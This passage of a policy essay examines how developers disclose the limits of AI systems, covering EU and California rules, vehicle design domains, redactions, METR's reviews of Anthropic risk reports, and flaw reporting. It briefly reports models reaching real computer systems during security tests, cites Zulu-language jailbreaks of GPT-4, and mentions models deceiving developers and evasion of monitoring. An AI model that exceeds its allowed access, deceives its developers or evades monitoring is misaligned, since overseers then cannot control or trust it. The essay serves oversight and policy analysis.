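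Chatbot companies could measure the effect of publishing a limit from their own records. OpenAI could count harmful requests in Zulu before and after the GPT-4 system card came out in March 2023, and again after the October papers, which named Zulu. It would have to compare those counts with counts for a language the papers didn't mention, because use of ChatGPT was growing quickly at the time. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* takes a precaution that would help here, following each software flaw for the same length of time after publication so that recent flaws don't look safer just because attackers have had less time to use them.

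## What must developers disclose, and what may they hold back?

Tiered disclosure lets a developer who finds a weakness give each audience the detail it can use, instead of telling everybody or nobody.

Operators decide where and when to use a system, so they need to know which conditions to avoid and what to do if those conditions arise anyway. Regulators need failure rates and the test records behind them to decide whether the system should be used at all. Outside testers need those records and access to the system itself to find limits that the developer missed. People exposed to a system, such as pedestrians near a driverless car, often haven't agreed to its use, and mainly need to know how it might hurt them. The wider public needs enough information to judge whether the developer and the regulator are doing their jobs.

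### One limit stated three ways

Suppose a company tests an invented robotaxi on 2,000 night-time approaches to deep water. On lit roads the car fails to stop in 5 of 1,800 approaches, or 0.3 per cent. On unlit roads it fails in 55 of 200, or 27.5 per cent. The company could state this limit in three ways:

| Audience | What they get |
|---|---|
| Passengers, pedestrians and the public | "The car may fail to stop for flood water at night. We may pause the service when flooding is likely." |
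| Dispatchers and remote operators | "The car often fails to stop for deep water on unlit roads. If flooding is forecast after dark, keep cars off the roads marked on this map." |
| Regulators and outside testers | The failure counts for lit and unlit roads, the depth, speed and sensor recordings for all 2,000 approaches, and a list of conditions that nobody tested |

The public version leaves out the lighting, the detail that would most help someone who wants to make a car drive into water. A passenger on a dark country road would also want to know it, but is not much worse off without it as long as the dispatchers follow their instructions.

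A short statement still has to warn about the right kind of error. A passenger would learn nothing about the failure from "Our cars are designed to avoid flooded roads", even though it would be true. OpenAI's footnote about English had a similar fault, since its only example was a safeguard that blocked too much. An overall failure rate of 3 per cent would also mislead, because it isn't the rate on either kind of road.

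The dispatchers' version has few numbers because many people will read it. If each reader had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking a document in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 39 per cent with 500 dispatchers and 2 per cent with 20 regulators and testers. A developer should therefore assume that the operators' version will leak, and write it so that the leak would be tolerable.

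Details that a developer might hold back sometimes become public after a failure. Waymo's recall documents were more specific about deep water than the public warning in the invented example.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Developers of these systems must give instructions to *deployers*, the organisations that use the systems. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires the instructions to include the accuracy and robustness that the developer has tested and that the deployer can expect, along with "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on either.

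Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes close to requiring developers to state validity limits. They must also describe circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. "When appropriate", the instructions must cover performance on particular groups of people and relevant information about the training and test data. Article 13 has no exception for security, and it requires the information to be complete. But it covers only circumstances the developer knows about or could foresee, so a weakness like KataGo's might fall outside it until somebody found it.

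A separate part of the Act makes developers of many high-risk systems put their instructions in a public EU database, but it exempts systems for policing, migration and border control. Disclosure is therefore tiered by type of use. Job applicants could read the instructions for a hiring tool, while the instructions for a police face-recognition system would go to the police and not to the public. People observed by the exempted systems have strong reasons to look for weaknesses. But a mistake by one of these systems can also badly harm an innocent person, who won't be able to look up when the system is unreliable.

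The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them when technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore leave it unchanged for years without owing its customers these instructions. The Act does not cover military systems.

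### Redactions under the EU code and SB 53

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. A voluntary EU code of practice helps their developers show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

Companies that sign the code promise to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but only as far as needed to assess or reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make safety or security measures less effective. The published summaries describe the results and safeguards at a high level. A company need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

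The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can ask for much more, including detailed descriptions of the tests, their results and the safeguards. One passage in the code comes close to the idea of a validated envelope. It suggests that developers document how the test environment differs from the real world, to show that a test is a good guide to real use. That documentation would be useful both to an attacker and to a company deciding whether to build on the model.

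The code's transparency chapter covers those companies separately. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they should receive the documentation they need within 14 days, unless there is a legitimate reason for delay. The code recommends releasing the documentation to the public but does not require it.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a transparency report with each new model (enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in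 damage.

The report must list the languages that the model supports, but it need not list the languages in which its safeguards have been tested. A developer could list Zulu without having checked a single refusal in Zulu. Requiring developers to list the languages covered by safety tests as well would have made disclosures like OpenAI's footnote standard. Attackers could use such a list to find untested languages, but the gap in GPT-4 was easy to find without one.

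SB 53 allows redactions that are "necessary to protect" trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original text for five years. The law doesn't give readers a right to see that text.

### Operational design domains

The AI Act leaves cars mostly to vehicle law, where duties to describe limits are more concrete. Before a company can deploy driverless cars in California, it has to tell the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) their operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they are designed to drive themselves. It also has to identify common conditions, such as snow, fog and wet roads, in which the cars can't do so reliably. Some of this information is public, including Waymo's statement and map and the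 conditions in Mercedes-Benz's permit. Those documents give the conditions for use but not the failure rates within them.

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to describe the ODD to the authority that approves the vehicle and to supply an operating manual for the people who run it. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the manufacturer to hand over a formal set of documents but lets it keep confidential analysis data on its own premises, where inspectors can examine it. Because the authority keeps no copy of that data, hackers can't steal it from there, but inspectors have to work from what they can read during the visit.

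| Rules | Who gets the detail | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 at the earliest | Organisations that use high-risk systems | The instructions for many systems, but not in policing, migration or border control |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office on request, and companies that build on the model | Summaries where necessary, with sensitive parts removed |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services, which gets summaries of risks from the developer's internal use | Transparency reports and, from large developers, safety frameworks, with redactions |
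| California vehicle rules | The DMV | The approved ODD |
| EU and UN vehicle rules | The approval authority and, through manuals, operators or users | No general right to see the approval file |

The vehicle rules force more precision about conditions than the rules for general-purpose models do.

### Who checks the redactions?

The obvious objection to these exceptions is that the company decides what to remove. A weakness that would help an attacker will often embarrass the company too, as with the Pentagon's restricted test reports, so a redaction justified on security grounds can also protect the company's reputation. The company might be acting in good faith. Its security staff will tend to see the danger in publishing a detail, and there may be nobody arguing for the customer who needs it.

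A reader can't tell from a redacted page whether the redaction was justified. SB 53 requires developers to give a justification, but a phrase such as "details of our monitoring, withheld for security" could describe either a harmless technical setting or evidence that the monitoring often fails. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should deter the worst abuses. But someone would still have to discover that a statement was misleading, and the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

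Regulators are better placed to find out what a developer has withheld. The European Union's July 2026 regulation gives the AI Office powers over the AI systems it supervises directly. The office can order access and explanations, appoint independent experts, and fine a company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Employees may also know what a redaction covers. The EU code discourages retaliation against staff who take concerns about systemic risks to the authorities, and California has a channel for employee reports. California's Attorney General will publish anonymised information about them every year from 2027.

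### What outside reviewers can add

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers another kind of check, where outsiders read the private version of a report and tell the public whether it changed their conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through *misalignment*, meaning aims or behaviour that their developers didn't intend. Anthropic gave the reviewers its internal report from August and the public a redacted version.

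The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models, including a section on important limitations. The public can't tell whether anything removed from the report would change the impression those pages give, though a reviewer with the internal version can.

The review disclosed the direction of the error but not the examples, which is enough for many purposes. A government deciding how much to trust the company's monitoring now has reason to trust it less, and the disclosure does little to help anyone trying to evade it.

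The October review was a fairly light check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could see what the company had removed for the public but could not independently see what it had left out of the internal version. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. During the publication process, the reviewers made clarifications and changed wording and some methodology, but they did not change their conclusions.

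If companies can veto the publication of reviews, even the reviews they leave alone become harder to interpret. If five of ten reviews are critical and companies quietly block three of those five, the public sees seven reviews, only two of them critical. Each of the seven could truthfully state that nobody had censored it. The EU code defines an independent external assessor as one free from the company's control in reaching conclusions. An assessor whose review the company can block may still meet that definition, but the public benefits less from the assessor's independence.

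A later assessment had better terms. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

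METR has done this with other companies too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Publishing such a statement poses almost no security risk to the companies. It can be wrong only if the reviewers misjudged which information was important or never received it.

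Preparing material for outside reviewers can also help a developer find incidents it missed. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models got into real computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the set in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

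In all four incidents, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The company did not know about the connection, so no redaction rule would have exposed it.

Arrangements with outside evaluators remain largely voluntary in the United States. SB 53 requires large developers to state the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use any.

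### Reporting a flaw

People outside a company find many of its AI system's limits, and they need somewhere to report them. Reporting is well established for ordinary software, where many companies have a team that handles reports and some run *bug bounties*, which pay people for flaws they find. Hall and colleagues write that equivalent practices for AI are still developing, and that researchers face risks because policies are unclear and vary between companies. For example, a researcher who tests a chatbot's refusals may be breaking its terms of use.

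They also point out that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, whichever attack reveals it. A developer who responds to a report by blocking only the prompt the researcher sent may close the case in its records and leave the model's weakness in that language unfixed.

The legal routes mostly begin only after something has gone badly wrong. The EU code and SB 53 set these deadlines for a first report to the authorities:

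| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| EU code: serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code: a death | 10 days |
| EU code: serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53: critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53: incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

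Under SB 53, *critical safety incidents* include a loss of control that injures somebody and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A jailbreak that works in Zulu but hasn't yet led to a catastrophe doesn't qualify. The EU code similarly ties its reporting deadlines to harm, although it asks companies to make it easier for users and other outsiders to report serious incidents. A person who finds a dangerous gap before anyone exploits it therefore depends mostly on the company's goodwill.

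Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information, which may show how many incidents there were but probably not which developers' systems were involved.

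These deadlines all cover reporting to an authority, and none requires a repair by a set date. Under the EU code, a company with an unresolved incident must send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A company could take a year to make the repair and still meet these deadlines.

A developer's response time depends first on how quickly it notices the problem. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident and roughly another month to publish its assessment. Repairs that require retraining are slower and less certain, as with the gap in GPT-4 that remained three months after OpenAI's warning. The quickest response to a credible report is often to narrow the conditions of use. Waymo can tighten its operating limits from one day to the next, and a developer could similarly withdraw a model from a task while it works on the flaw.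 Withdrawing a model from a whole language would be harsh, because it would cut off every honest speaker to stop a few attackers.

Outsiders can rarely compare how quickly companies fix problems in their AI systems, because few publish the dates. Red Hat, a software company, has proposed that developers publish a *system card* for each AI system, with a link to a dated list of the safety and security issues they have fixed. It has published a card for its own customer chatbot. Such a list gives attackers little to use against a system that runs only on the company's servers, since the old version is gone. But if people have downloaded the model, the list would reveal weaknesses in copies that are still running. The list also leaves out unfixed issues, so a short one could mean that the system is sound or that the developer repairs very little. Adding the date each issue was reported would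 at least show how long the company took to fix it.
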